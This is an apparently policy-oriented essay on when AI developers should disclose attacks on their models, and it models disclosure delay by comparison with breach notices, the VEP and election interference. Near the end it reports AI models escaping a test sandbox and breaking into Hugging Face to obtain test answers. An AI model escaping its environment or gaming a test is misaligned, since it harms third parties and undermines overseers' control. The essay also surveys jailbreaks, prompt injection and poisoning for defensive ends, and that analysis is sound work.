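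Effort also seems to matter a lot. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tested four leading models under identical conditions in July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. If two companies can withstand a $300 attack, scientific difficulty is probably not the main reason a third can't. Surviving FAR.AI's test does not mean a model is secure against other attacks, since the British institute had broken GPT-5.6 Sol the same month.

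### Shared techniques and models nobody can recall

A complete fix at one company may leave its competitors exposed. 0DIN (2026), which runs a bug bounty for AI models, lists a single jailbreak against 13 models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba. A researcher disclosed it in July 2025, and 0DIN published it 213 days later. One of the models is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so the technique still worked on a model released months after the disclosure. But 0DIN rated the jailbreak as low severity, and the companies may have decided it wasn't worth fixing.

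Attackers can also develop techniques on models they run themselves, where no company can watch. A guest on CyberScoop's podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks that worked on small open-weight models and then transferred directly to leading commercial systems.

When a technique works on several companies' models, the first company to fix it can't safely publish while the others' customers are still unprotected. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies a version of this principle to software. When a flaw affects many projects at once, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information and support to respond before the flaw becomes public. Taken literally, such a rule would let one unresponsive developer delay publication forever, so it needs a final date.

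Attacks on open-weight models are harder to fix because a developer can release a safer version but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. A safer version still helps against prompt injection, since the victim is usually the person running the model and has good reason to install it. It helps less against jailbreaks, where the person running the model is the attacker and will keep the old version. That person can often remove the model's safeguards with a little extra training anyway, and then has no need for a jailbreak. Fear of copycats is therefore a poor reason to delay publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model, unless the same jailbreak also works on closed models.

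A test by MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, provides some evidence on how well models withstand known techniques. It measures how much less safe a model becomes under attack. In an earlier version of the test, none of 39 models was as safe under attack as it was normally.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the benchmark, reports results for eleven known attacks on eight open-weight systems, starting from 264 hazardous prompts. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without the attacks to 18.65% with them. The average increase was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller systems and, if the overall average counts each system equally, roughly zero for the five larger ones.

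Three of the larger systems even gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have been robust, failed to interpret the disguised requests, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The result suggests that a known technique can lose most of its effect on some models while working well on others. Maple and colleagues kept the exact prompts and templates private, partly so that developers couldn't tune their models to the test, but let authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine them.

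### Which attacks a company can repair

The table lists the main kinds of attack roughly from easiest to hardest to fix. The order is a judgement based on a few cases, and a new defence could change it.

| Attack | Possible repair | What would remain | Is it worth waiting for the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider tampering | Restore the system prompt and restrict access | Very little | Yes, but it should take only days |
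| Reasoning theft through a software flaw | Change how the software handles reasoning | Little, after a redesign | Yes |
| A particular jailbreak | Train the model or a classifier to block it | Some variants, and more refusals of harmless requests | Often, for a few weeks |
| Data poisoning | Remove the planted material and retrain | The behaviour of the current model until then | Only if retraining is close |
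| Prompt injection | Limit what the model can do with outside text | The underlying confusion between text and instructions | Rarely |
| Distillation through ordinary questions | Ban accounts and restrict access | Any customer's ability to ask questions | Rarely |

The reasoning theft that OpenAI detected in July is an encouraging example. The attack exploited ordinary software around the model. The first patch wasn't enough, but after OpenAI redesigned that software, hardly any attempts succeeded in its internal tests. A company may therefore need to wait for a redesign before it can say that a technique no longer works.

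Prompt injection superficially resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone slips commands into a database query. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text, and no developer has found an equally reliable way to keep them apart. A company can still limit the damage with precautions such as requiring human approval for sensitive emails. These work regardless of how the attack is worded, and the company can recommend them immediately.

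Data poisoning is hard to fix for a different reason. Bieringer and colleagues say that it may be impossible to prove exactly what caused a model's behaviour, even though researchers understand the trade-offs between some poisoning attacks and defences fairly well. A developer might remove a set of planted web pages from its training data without knowing whether it has found them all.

Companies can also reduce the harm from attacks they can't block. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of a conversation after each of its answers. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger detector rated as potentially harmful and 94% of the most urgent ones. Anthropic says the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that its other methods missed.

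This kind of monitoring can catch copycats who use a new technique, because a reviewer can see that an answer is dangerous without recognising the jailbreak that produced it. It comes too late if the attacker wanted only one answer. The method also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, or 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. That rate is acceptable for deciding what staff should look at first, but much too high for banning people automatically.

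### Adding the unfixable part to the model of delay

The earlier model of delay assumed that a company could eventually remove all the harm copycats would do. Let f be the share of that harm that no repair will ever remove. The total loss from publishing on day T is then

L(T) = C·(f + (1−f)·e^(−T/τ)) + sT

As before, C is the copycat harm if the company publishes before fixing anything, τ is the time scale of the repair in days, and s is the harm from each day of silence. The best delay is τ·ln(C(1−f)/(sτ)), or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With the same invented values as before (C = 100, τ = 20 and s = 1), the results are:

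| Share that is never fixable (f) | Best delay | Total loss at the best delay | Saving over publishing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 days | 52 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 28 days | 68 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 18 days | 88 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 0 days | 100 | 0 |

The unfixable share, f, includes harm done with other companies' models. If a developer repairs its own model completely, but 40% of the potential harm would come from copycats using the models of competitors that never respond, then f is 0.4 and the best delay falls from 32 days to 22.

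When f reaches 0.8, waiting for a fix gains nothing. A company can then either publish everything immediately, for a loss of 100, or never publish, for a loss of 1 a day. Never publishing leads to a smaller loss only if the technique becomes useless within 100 days and nobody else reveals it in the meantime.

The remaining choice is to publish a warning that leaves out the technique. If the warning reduces the daily harm from 1 to 0.2, the company could keep the technique secret for about 450 days before secrecy caused more harm than releasing it at the best time. This works only if the warning doesn't reveal the technique, which is harder to ensure now that AI can turn a vague hint into a working attack.

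A warning of this kind can still tell outsiders which weaknesses attackers are exploiting. Bieringer and colleagues point out that this is the valuable information, because virtually all models have known types of weakness. They also propose that organisations collect harmful prompts and other attack data and release them in batches. Developers would have time to change who can access their models before each batch came out, and could then use it to prepare their next defences.

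With the values above, two weeks of work would halve the danger from a fully fixable technique, but reduce it by only a tenth if f were 0.8. A company won't know f on the day it detects an attack, but it can estimate f by having its staff, or another AI model, reword the attack many times and seeing how many versions still get through.

If f turns out to be 0.8, the company has lost only about 4 units by waiting those two weeks. If the technique turns out to be fully fixable, the company would have lost 48 more units by publishing on the first day than by publishing at the best time. A company that sees even a one-in-ten chance of a complete repair should therefore wait and test, unless each day of silence is much more harmful than in this example.

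### Could severity set the length of the delay?

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, which it is developing with its partners in Project Glasswing. The framework grades jailbreaks that help with hacking from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

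- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of target or task does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if they think the score understates the danger. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it is CJS-0 regardless of the other answers. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every security scanner can already detect the flaw.

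The draft sets no deadlines. An obvious way to add them is to give more severe jailbreaks longer embargoes, and the model of delay partly supports this. If C doubles to 200 and the technique is fully fixable, the best delay rises from 32 days to 46.

Two factors that raise a jailbreak's severity rating also make delaying disclosure less useful. A technique that is already public gets the highest score for ease of access, although keeping quiet about it protects hardly anyone. Assessors can also raise the rating when no fix is expected, which is when a delay helps least. Such a jailbreak may be dangerous enough for the company to withhold the instructions indefinitely, but that doesn't justify delaying the announcement that the weakness exists.

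Software security uses the opposite rule. Anthropic's upcoming disclosure deadlines, for example, are shorter for serious flaws than for minor ones, and shortest for flaws already under attack. Short deadlines put pressure on whoever can fix the flaw. If the same rule were applied to jailbreaks that nobody can fix, the most dangerous ones would be published first.

Severity ratings would be more useful if assessors scored each jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if the details had been published. A technique that only a trusted researcher knows scores zero for ease of access, but would get the maximum score if the company published it. If that raised its overall severity by a level or two, the company would have a strong reason to withhold the details. A technique already in circulation would get nearly the same rating both times, so secrecy would be hard to justify. Assessors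 could also score a redacted account to check whether the redactions meaningfully lowered the severity.

The scores depend on who gives them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity, because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. If severe jailbreaks earned longer embargoes, a company that wanted to keep an attack quiet could have an incentive to overstate its severity. Ferreira compares the Frontier Model Forum's November proposal to the standard severity scores for software flaws. If companies published their scores, the proposal would make it easier to spot a company whose scores were consistently out of line.

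A severity score would also need to come with an estimate of how much of the problem the company can fix. CNAS recommends that two US agencies, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the NSA, reproduce each reported jailbreak and try variants of it on models from across the industry, mainly to judge severity. Repeating the tests after each developer's fix would also show how many variants still worked, and on whose models.

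## Do security delays end? Breach notices, government-held software flaws and election interference

A company that retests its model after each fix will often find a few variants of the attack that still work, and could cite them as a reason to delay disclosure further. Critics of secrecy fear that repeated extensions, each reasonable, make temporary delays permanent. AI companies have too short a record to test that fear, but governments have delayed disclosure for security reasons in other fields for years. The cases below are only comparisons, because none is an attack on an AI system.

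### Four business days, unless the Attorney General intervenes

Since December 2023, companies listed on American stock markets have had to announce a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They report it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for telling the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, about important events. They must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper their response.

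Only the US Attorney General can permit a delay, and only if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Guidelines from the Department of Justice (2023) set out the steps:

1. The company contacts the FBI, preferably before it has decided whether the incident is material, and explains what harm publication would do. A government agency can also start the process if the company agrees.
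2. The FBI consults other agencies and sends the Justice Department its assessment.
3. The Attorney General decides within the four business days and notifies the SEC in writing. The first delay lasts up to 30 days.
4. The Attorney General can renew the delay for up to 30 days. Whoever wants the renewal should ask at least five business days before the first delay ends, and estimate how long the danger will last.
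5. In "extraordinary circumstances", the Attorney General can add up to 60 more days, but only for national security.
6. After that, the SEC itself has to grant any further delay.

A delay can therefore last at most 120 days without a special order from the SEC. A company that has requested a delay but has no answer by the fourth day must still publish, according to Skadden's *FBI, DOJ and SEC Publish Guidance* (2023). If the Attorney General decides during the delay that the danger has passed, the company then has four business days to file, as Mondaq's *Corp Fin Issues New CDIs on Delaying Form 8-Ks* explains.

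Under the guidelines, a delay depends on whether the announcement would be dangerous, not whether the attack was. The Justice Department expects that companies can usually avoid any danger by describing the attack in general terms. Its exceptions include techniques with no known defence, repairs to critical infrastructure that would fail if the attackers learned of them, confidential sources, and imminent arrests or seizures. These resemble the strongest operational-security objections. Embarrassment and diplomacy aren't on the list, although the exception for "information relating to U.S. national security" could cover a lot. The Attorney General can also delay only part of an announcement, for example by letting a company say when an attack happened but not how.

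### AT&T and F5

AT&T was reportedly the first company to get a delay, according to SC Media. On 19 April 2024 it learned that someone claimed to have copied its call logs. AT&T said in its filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), a site that tracks such reports, that the thieves copied files from a cloud service between 14 and 25 April, so they were still taking data six days after the company learned of the claim. The files showed which numbers nearly all of its wireless customers had called or texted over six months of 2022 and on one day in January 2023. They didn't include names or the content of messages, but AT&T acknowledged that people can often find the name behind a number online.

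The other publicly known case is F5, which makes software and equipment that many large companies use to manage network traffic. According to CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor*, the attackers had long-term access to F5's systems and stole parts of its source code and information about flaws it was still fixing.

| | AT&T | F5 |
|---|---|---|
| Company learned of the breach | 19 April 2024 | 9 August 2025 |
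| Justice Department approved a delay | 9 May | 12 September |
| Justice Department renewed it | 5 June | No known renewal |
| Company published | 12 July | 15 October |
| Days from approval to publication | 64 | 33 |
| Days from discovery to publication | 84 | 67 |

Both companies said they had filed on time. A delay runs from the day the announcement was originally due, so their filing dates are consistent with that if AT&T's announcement was due on 13 May and F5's on 15 September. AT&T would then have used all 60 days of its two delays, and F5 all 30 days of its single delay. If so, neither company published until it had to, which suggests the limit mattered. A third delay for AT&T would have had to meet the stricter "extraordinary circumstances" test.

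The same arithmetic implies that AT&T took about 18 days, and F5 about 31, to decide that its breach was material. The rule prohibits unreasonable delay in making that decision but sets no deadline, so a company that wanted more time could get some without asking anyone.

The delay helped F5's customers because the company released software updates when it announced the breach, so they could act on the news at once. If F5 had announced the breach earlier, other attackers would have learned that someone had a list of its unrepaired flaws and that there was no fix yet.

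It is harder to tell what AT&T's delay achieved. The FBI told KrebsOnSecurity (2024) that AT&T had reported the breach before deciding whether it was material, and that the two had shared intelligence that helped the investigation. At least one person was in custody by July. The Justice Department told Scripps News that the case "met the standard", without saying why. Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to the Attorney General in August asking for an explanation.

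A possible reason for the delay emerged the following January, in Fortune's *FBI has warned agents it believes hackers stole their call logs* (2025). Call logs can connect an agent to a confidential informant, so the FBI may have wanted time to protect its sources. If so, the delay was easy to justify, and the government could have said in July 2024, without naming anyone, that it had protected people at risk. AT&T's customers also had sensitive contacts, such as a journalist's sources or a patient's clinic, and nobody warned them for 84 days.

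Only two delays are known in nearly three years, though there may be others that companies didn't mention. It is unlikely that many old cases are still secret, because any delay beyond 120 days would need an order from the SEC.

Most of the criticism comes from companies that find delays too hard to get. In May 2025 five financial trade associations asked the SEC to abolish Item 1.05. SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident* (2025) argues that the rule makes companies disclose attacks that are still going on, and that criminals exploit it. In November 2023, before the requirement was in force, a ransomware gang reported one of its victims, MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the gang's attack.

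The rule still stood in April 2026, when the same associations repeated their request during a wider review of company disclosures. SEC chair Atkins had invited comments in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) calls the process for obtaining a delay too narrow and complicated, especially for small companies, and points out that a government shutdown could hold up the agencies that must approve a delay.

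The associations also report that filings under Item 1.05 more than halved in 2025, as companies moved to Item 8.01, which is for voluntary announcements and has no four-day deadline. They take this as evidence that the rule is unnecessary. But a drop was also to be expected after the SEC told companies in May 2024 to stop using Item 1.05 for immaterial incidents. Some companies may also have learned to call an incident immaterial, in which case the deadline never applies.

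### Flaws the government keeps for itself

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is how the US government decides whether to tell a software company about a flaw that one of its agencies has found. An intelligence agency may want to keep the flaw secret so it can break into a foreign government's computers. But if American hospitals use the same software, they stay exposed until the company fixes the flaw.

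The White House published the current charter in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw that isn't public must submit it to a secretariat at the NSA, which alerts the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to respond. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury, Homeland Security and the CIA. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.

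The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. It groups the considerations under four headings:

- defence: how many people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a fix
- intelligence, law enforcement and military operations: how valuable the flaw is, and whether the agency could get the same information in another way
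- commerce: what would happen to the government's relations with industry if people learned that it had known
- international relations: what would happen to its relations with other countries

The board can also choose something between silence and full disclosure, such as telling people how to protect themselves without describing the flaw. If it decides to disclose, the agency should tell the vendor within seven business days where possible. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it must reconsider every year until the government discloses the flaw or it becomes public some other way, with no limit on the total delay.

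The published figures are a poor guide to how many flaws the government keeps. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The rest included some that vendors had fixed before the agency told them. But the NSA did not say when it disclosed the flaws, as Joseph Menn pointed out for Reuters that November. The agency could have used a flaw for years, told the vendor once it was no longer useful, and still counted it towards the 91%.

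A 2019 law requires an annual report to Congress with a public section. The first public figures under it covered 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws. Ten of them had been through the process in an earlier year, so yearly reviews sometimes end the secrecy. But outsiders don't know how many flaws the board reviewed again that year, so they can't tell whether ten is most of them or a small fraction.

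Critics also object to the process itself. The charter is a policy that a president can change. A bill to put the process into law was introduced days after the WannaCry attack of May 2017, but it didn't pass. Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, who had both worked on cybersecurity at the White House, proposed in 2016 that Homeland Security should run the secretariat instead of the NSA, which has an interest in keeping flaws secret. The process also exempts flaws covered by agreements with private sellers or foreign partners. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California. It then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of a tool but not the details of how the tool worked.

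### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and that the intelligence it produced was exceptional. They had also discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

Someone then stole the tool, EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began advertising NSA material in August 2016. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, infected hundreds of thousands of machines in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The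 British and American governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry. The NotPetya attack in June also used EternalBlue.

EternalBlue is the best-known example of a delay that had no end date. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw once it had lost control of the tool. The public doesn't know whether the board ever reviewed the flaw, or what reasons anyone gave for keeping it secret. An agency weighing a flaw's value against the risk that someone else will discover it also has to consider the risk of theft, since even the NSA, presumably one of the best-protected organisations in the world, failed to keep its tool secure.

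The attack is less clear evidence that earlier disclosure would have prevented the damage. When WannaCry appeared, the fix had been available for 59 days, but the victims hadn't installed it or were using versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, far more computers would have had the fix by 2017, and North Korea might have had to build its own tool. But anyone able to work out the flaw from the fix could then have attacked users who were slow to install it in 2012. The strongest conclusion is that warning Microsoft before the leak helped a great deal, and that the NSA had been relying on luck to be able to give that warning in time.

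### How soon does somebody else find the same flaw?

Keeping a flaw secret protects nobody if an adversary already knows about it. Two studies from 2017 produced very different estimates of how often this rediscovery happens.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 software flaws for which a private research group had built working exploits between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that in a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile. On average, a flaw became public after 6.9 years.

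In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 reported flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system. They counted how often two people reported the same flaw, and estimated that 15 to 20% of flaws were found by a second person within a year. In Android, about 14% were found again within 60 days.

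| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | A private stockpile with working exploits | Flaws reported to developers |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider finds the flaw and it becomes public | A second person reports the flaw |
| Rediscovered within a year | About 5.7% | 15 to 20% |
| What the method misses | Other groups that found the flaw and kept quiet | Anyone who found the flaw and didn't report it |

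Much of the difference comes from the flaws themselves. People who report flaws in Chrome often use similar automated tools on the same code, and the prospect of a reward draws them to the same parts of it. A group that sells or uses exploits has a reason to look for flaws that others will miss and to discard the obvious ones. Government stockpiles are probably more like RAND's sample, so 5.7% may be the better starting point for the VEP.

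But the RAND figure can't include cases where a hostile agency finds a flaw and uses it in secret, which matter most. Both figures could therefore underestimate how many flaws an adversary also knows about. If the board keeps 100 flaws, outsiders will have found and published about six before the next annual review by RAND's estimate. By the higher estimate, someone else will have found 15 to 20. Either way, an annual review is slow compared with the 30-day renewals for company announcements.

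Both studies also predate AI tools that find software flaws. Anthropic said it shortened its disclosure deadlines because of faster rediscovery. A government that still relied on the 2017 figures would probably keep flaws secret for too long.

The higher estimate seems closer to the truth for manipulation attempts. Jailbreakers use similar methods on a few popular models, much like the people who report browser flaws, and they don't need to read any code. Nobody has measured the rate, but a developer could estimate it from its own records by counting how often a second user independently finds a technique the developer already knows about.

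### Warning voters about foreign interference

Publication carries an extra risk during an election because the announcement can help the attacker. If a foreign government spreads a false story about a candidate, officials who denounce the story also repeat it. If the foreign government wants people to distrust the result, an official warning may add to that distrust. Interference also usually hurts one side more than the other, so the warning can look like a favour to a political party.

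American officials faced all of these problems in 2016. In June the Democratic National Committee revealed that Russian hackers had broken into its network, and in July WikiLeaks published thousands of its emails. The Washington Post later reported that by early August the CIA had told President Obama that Vladimir Putin was directly involved. Obama wanted leaders of both parties in Congress to support a public warning. At a meeting in September, the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, reportedly questioned the intelligence and said he would treat a public accusation against Russia as partisan.

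The government finally accused Russia on 7 October, 32 days before the vote, in a short statement from the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence. Within hours, news coverage had shifted to a recording of Donald Trump boasting about groping women and a new batch of stolen Democratic emails. The statement didn't mention Russia's campaign of fake social media accounts, which the public learned about in detail only in 2017. Homeland Security waited until September 2017 to tell officials in 21 states that Russian hackers had targeted their election systems.

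The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2020 that several things had held the administration back, including the heated political atmosphere, the worry that a warning would damage confidence in the election, and uncertainty over who was responsible. These difficulties were real, but no rule set out who should decide, what evidence was enough, or when the decision was due. Each reason for waiting also got stronger as the vote approached, so officials who hesitated in August faced a harder decision in October.

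Canada tried to solve this in 2019 by giving the decision to people who weren't running for office. Under its Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, a panel of five senior civil servants watches for interference during the campaign. They are the head of the civil service, the national security adviser and the top officials for justice, public safety and foreign affairs. If they agree that one incident, or several together, threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair election, they tell the party leaders and then the public.

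The panel made no announcement in the 2019 and 2021 elections. In 2021, false claims about Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of parliament, spread on the Chinese messaging app WeChat and in other Chinese-language media. They misrepresented his proposal for a register of foreign agents. Officials saw the material but couldn't establish that the Chinese government was behind it, and the panel didn't consider it a threat to the election as a whole. Chiu lost his seat. The threshold applies to the national election, so interference could decide one district's result without meeting that threshold.

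Canadians learned much of this from intelligence leaks to the press in 2022 and 2023, which led to a public inquiry under the judge Marie-Josée Hogue. In her final report, in January 2025, Hogue found that interference hadn't changed which party won either election, although it might have affected the result in a few districts. She called the manipulation of information the biggest risk to Canadian democracy. She also criticised the government for sometimes acting too slowly and for telling the public too little about foreign interference.

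Hogue's findings partly vindicate the panel. Canada had no national emergency to announce in 2019 or 2021, and a dramatic press conference might have done more harm than the posts about Chiu. But under the protocol, the panel could in practice only raise a public alarm or stay silent, and nothing required it to publish the lesser incidents after the vote.

In Canada's April 2025 election, officials added regular press briefings by a government task force, a middle option between saying nothing and having the panel declare that the election was under threat. On 7 April the task force reported that a popular WeChat account with links to the Chinese Communist Party had been spreading posts about Mark Carney, the prime minister. The latest post it described was from 25 March, 13 days earlier. The panel never declared a threat. Routine briefings make each announcement less dramatic, and so less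 likely to look like an attempt to help one party. An AI company that caught someone planting false claims about a candidate in its chatbot's sources could use the same approach, provided it had been publishing regular reports before the campaign started.

### What happens if nobody acts

| System | Who decides | Standard | Time limit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcements | Attorney General | Secrecy only if publication poses a substantial risk | 120 days, unless the SEC extends it | Both known delays ended within the limit |
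| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Board of agencies | Secrecy only for an overriding interest | None, but an annual review | 39 flaws disclosed in 2023, number still secret unknown |
| United States, 2016 | President and advisers | None | None | Partial statement 32 days before the vote |
| Canada, 2019 and 2021 | Five civil servants | Publication only if the election is under threat | None | No announcement, leaks and an inquiry later |

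The delays that reliably ended had a fixed limit, a named decision-maker, and renewals that became harder to get each time. The VEP also has named decision-makers, written criteria and regular renewal, but it has no fixed limit, and some flaws stay secret for years. Canada had named decision-makers and a clear standard, but its panel published nothing.

The systems also differ in what happens if officials do nothing. A listed company must disclose a breach unless the Attorney General steps in, so inaction leads to disclosure. Under the VEP, a flaw that the board has decided to keep stays secret until somebody persuades the board to change its mind. Canada's panel could announce something only if all five members agreed. What happens by default may matter more than the exact number of days, because indecision is common and each of these decisions involves several agencies.

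Written reasons seem to have made less difference, at least to the public. The Attorney General has to notify the SEC in writing, but the public still has no official explanation of why the Justice Department delayed AT&T's announcement. Written reasons may have made officials more careful, but that would be hard to see from outside.

Three fields are too few to establish what causes a delay to end, and they differ in more than their rules. News of a breach usually gets less sensitive with time, whereas a secret software flaw can stay useful to an intelligence agency for years. If Congress imposed a 120-day limit on the VEP, agencies might comply, or they might buy more tools under contracts that exempt those tools from review. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because a delay that never ended would be the hardest to find.

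## Who decides when the delay is over

When an AI company catches someone attacking its models, it usually decides for itself when to tell the public. The American four-day disclosure rule applies only to listed companies, and only to incidents that matter to investors. The July campaign against OpenAI might well have failed that test. Legislators have written reporting rules specifically for AI, but mostly with accidents and disasters in mind.

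### The reporting laws

Four sets of rules come closest to taking the decision away from companies. This is how they stood in early December 2026:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What becomes public | Does a failed manipulation attempt count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or law enforcement if the threat is imminent | An anonymous yearly summary | No |
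| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice, in force | Serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office | Nothing automatically | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting since September 2026 | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours for a first warning | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Affected users get a warning, and authorities can tell the public | Only as a voluntary report |

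A report under SB 53 can be very short. According to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack, it includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill gives the 15-day and 24-hour deadlines. Members of the public can file reports too, so a researcher who knew about an incident could tell the state even if the company didn't.

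The public can't obtain these reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. The office's first yearly report to the Legislature is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), so Californians are still waiting for the first summary almost a year after the law took effect.

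The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category covers the theft of a model's files, but probably not the extraction of a model's reasoning through ordinary accounts, as happened in July, because OpenAI says the people who did this didn't break its encryption or get into a database.

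The Cyber Resilience Act fits attacks better because it was written with software and its attackers in mind. A manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw in its product must send details within 72 hours of finding out, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also tell the affected users, and if it doesn't, the national response team can tell them. For security reasons, the response team can delay passing a report to other countries' teams, but only for as long as strictly necessary.

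However, the Act covers products more clearly than online services. A coding agent that people install on their computers seems to fall under it, but a direct connection to a model on OpenAI's servers probably doesn't. Companies may voluntarily report foiled attacks as "near misses".

### What the laws miss

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environment, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. The breach involved no attacker, but it shows how much can fall outside the American laws, and the same legal definitions would apply to an attack.

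In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report the incident under SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. All three share one definition of a "critical safety incident", and three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage.

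The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls. It applies only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, or might have just used every available means to solve the task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, and apparently didn't expect an attack on a real company. The higher risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to meet, because nobody was hurt and the damage was limited. A company often can't tell whether all these conditions hold until it has investigated, even though a report is meant to produce that information.

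Manipulation attempts fit the definition even less well, because the law covers a model deceiving its developer, and in a jailbreak or prompt injection a person deceives the model. A company could catch a foreign government poisoning its training data and not have to report it to California if nobody had been hurt yet.

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Companies could send a simple notice while still dealing with an incident and a fuller report afterwards. Governments could then warn exposed companies and, where appropriate, the public.

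This seems a sensible threshold for manipulation attempts, because OpenAI acts against so many accounts each week for distillation alone that a separate report on each would make the few important ones hard to find. The July campaign would qualify, since it showed that attackers were using a flaw OpenAI had been unable to reproduce. An account banned for a familiar trick would be counted only in a quarterly total.

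OpenAI itself has asked for mandatory rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, concedes on the company's behalf that leading developers "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI supports a duty to notify an organisation promptly if a model gets past that organisation's security during development or testing and reaches protected data. This duty would have covered Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have helped people who had posted agents' logs with passwords in them, because in their case outsiders were attacking the model. Jailbreaks also fall outside OpenAI's *CVE Assignment Policy*, which governs when the company lists a flaw in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

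### What the deciders stand to gain

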